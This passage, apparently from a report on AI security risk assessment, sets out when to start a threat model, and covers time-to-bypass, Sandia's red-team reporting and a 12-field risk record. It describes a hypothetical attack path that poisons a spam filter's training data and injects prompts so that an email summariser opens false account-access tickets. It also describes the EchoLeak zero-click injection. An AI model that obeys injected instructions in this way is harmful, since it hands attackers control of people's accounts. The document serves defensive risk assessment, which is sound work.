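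Threat models are useful because they can change what a company does. The form would have led the vendor to improve the filter, because two of the three entries place most of the risk there. The threat model shows that a control on tickets would reduce the risk more and would also work against attackers who never touch the training data.

However, threat modelling is slow and its results depend on who does it. Scandariato's student teams missed about two thirds of the threats that applied. Nagaraja and Bahsi also observe that many early threat modelling efforts list threats one by one without joining them, and such a list would have hidden the ticket path just as the form did. These are good reasons not to treat a threat model as complete, but a single correct path can still justify making one, and nobody has measured how many threats a completed template misses. An analyst can also look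 for sequences of threats by starting from the harm, here a stolen account, and working backwards through the steps that would have to come first.

### When a template answer should lead to a threat model

Since most companies can't threat-model everything, they need a rule for moving from one method to the other. The Foundation's own condition for its more detailed checks, "sufficient" motive, is too vague for this. A workable rule is to start a threat model if any of these is true:

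1. An outsider can put data into the product, and some part of the product acts on the result in another system without a person checking it first.
2. The team has given a risk a low rating because of a defence that another answer describes as open to attack.
3. An answer is "unknown", and the worst plausible consequence exceeds a limit that the company has set in advance, such as a sum of money or any physical injury.

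The rule uses facts the form already collects, apart from the limit in the third condition. The fictional product meets the first two conditions. A model that sorts an employee's holiday photographs would normally meet none of them. The same is true of a model that suggests labels for support tickets, if a person approves each label. Somebody outside the product's team should apply the rule, because the team has an interest in avoiding the work. The threat model can cover only the part of the product that met the condition, as the one above does.

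Willison (2025) uses a narrower test for products with language models, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, combined all three. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have stolen an organisation's data by sending one email, with no action by the victim. The test is easy to remember, and meeting it is a good reason to start a threat model at once. But it covers only data theft, and the attacker in the ticket path succeeds without the summariser sending anything out. A company that relied on the trifecta alone could have let this product through, which is why the first condition covers any action in another system.

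### Time-to-bypass and response time

AI Village also proposed two measurements that neither the form nor the threat model includes. Time-to-bypass is how long a model is in use before someone finds a way past it. Response time is how long the vendor then takes to react.

Suppose attackers take an average of 30 days to bypass the filter, and the chance is the same every day. With retraining every 7 days, the chance that they succeed before the next retraining is:

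1 − e^(−7/30) = 0.21

If the average rises to 60 days, the chance falls to 0.11. These figures reflect what actual attackers do, unlike an attack success rate from a test. A manager can also compare them with the retraining schedule.

The vendor will count only the bypasses it notices, though, so a filter that nobody monitors will appear to resist attack longest. Retraining closes a bypass only if users have reported the messages that got through, and in this product the attacker files reports too. The vendor can't stop retraining, because spam changes quickly, and AI Village suggests that spam models may need retraining every week. It could instead give less weight to reports from new accounts. AI Village mentions that Facebook's 2018 spam model relied on users' behaviour and ignored the content of messages, because behaviour is harder to fake.

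Response time matters more for the summariser, which the vendor can't retrain because the laboratory controls the model. Researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* dates the fix to May, about four months later. The vendor could respond within minutes if it could switch off tickets and leave summaries on. A response-time target in the record would give the vendor a reason to build that control before it needs it.

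AI Village adds that training a model to resist adversarial examples, besides reducing accuracy, can shorten time-to-bypass. Its only evidence for the shorter time-to-bypass is the experience of security teams. Even so, the vendor should measure time-to-bypass after adding such a defence, rather than list it as a control and assume that it helps.

### The record that Sandia's researchers recommend

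*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the report a red team should write. The report covers the model's expected performance, ordinary security flaws, attacks on the model, data leaks through it, and how each of these would affect the application. It has to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the attacks, so the vendor should keep the test messages in a restricted file and cite that file in the main record.

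The most useful requirement from Smith and colleagues is that testers write down what they could not assess, why, and what risk this leaves. A reader of the vendor's form would not learn that the team had tested only the filter. Smith and colleagues also rate how much an assessment needs each kind of material. For attacks on the model, they rate the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as "critical", meaning that testers cannot do a satisfactory job without them, and documentation as only "medium".

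The vendor has all of this material for the filter but not for the summariser. Applied strictly, the table would mean that nobody can properly assess the summariser for adversarial attacks. That conclusion is right for any backdoors planted in its training data, but too strict for prompt injection, which a tester can try by sending emails. The vendor should record a success rate for prompt injection and "not assessable" for backdoors.

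Their rubric for rating a model as high, medium or low risk is less helpful here. One row, on trust in the model, covers defences against attacks, explanations that an expert has checked, and measures of uncertainty. Read literally, the rubric allows a model with any one of these to qualify as medium risk, so a filter that reports its confidence could be rated medium risk with no defence against attacks.

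### A minimum record

The cases in this and earlier sections suggest 12 fields. This is how the vendor might complete them for the ticket path:

| Field | Example | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Employees' accounts | Microsoft's matrix rates copying a model as low impact, even if the model is a lender's main trade secret |
| Attacker and motive | A fraudster who wants access to an account | In one survey, workers who feared automation had sabotaged the labelling, which a team thinking only of fraud would miss |
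| Access | A trial account and an email address | Shostack showed that an attack on X-rays required write access to a clinic's image store, which Microsoft's description had overlooked |
| Entry point | Users' reports and incoming mail | The Husky AI threat list left out misleading pictures on websites that the search engine might find |
| Consequence | Support staff give the attacker control of an account | Nagaraja and Bahsi's scores give altered treatment and an unavailable record the same impact |
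| Controls | Accuracy check (step 1), filter (step 2), confirmation of tickets (step 3) | Hashes protect stored training data but do nothing about a message that is already poisoned when it arrives |
| Test evidence | Filter of 5 October 2026 accepted 40 of 400 messages; steps 1 and 3 untested | Injection succeeded 20 times as often against GPT-6 Luna as against GPT-6 Astra |
| Reasoning for the ratings | Guesses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for one campaign | Without reasons, a reader can't tell a considered rating from one that somebody copied |
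| Residual risk | 0.0375 per campaign once employees confirm tickets | The Foundation's form has no place for it, and the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge it |
| Decision | Require confirmation; accept the rest until the next review | An auditor needs to know whether the company fixed a weakness or chose to live with it |
| Owner | The manager of the ticket feature, by name | The Foundation's companion guideline gives each product an owner, but not each attack |
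| Review trigger | A new tool or permission, a new language model, or any bypass; otherwise every three months | Microsoft suggests repeating its assessment annually or "bi-annually", and the vendor replaces the filter 52 times a year |

The vendor needs one such record for each serious attack path, not one for each product. Time-to-bypass and response time can go under test evidence once the product has been in use long enough to measure them.

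Residual risk is the easiest field to misread. The figure of 0.0375 is based on the assumption that confirmation only halves the chance of a false ticket, because some employees will confirm tickets without reading them. It also applies to a single campaign. If ten independent attackers tried in a year, the chance of at least one false ticket would be about 32%, compared with 54% without confirmation. A manager who saw only "3.75%" might accept a risk that they would reject if it were described as "about one in three this year", so the record should include the expected number of attempts or mark it as unknown.

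The vendor could remove this consequence by blocking the summariser from opening tickets about account access. Employees would then have to request access changes themselves, a small inconvenience compared with a stolen account. If the vendor decides against the block, the decision field should record the reason and the name of the person who decided.
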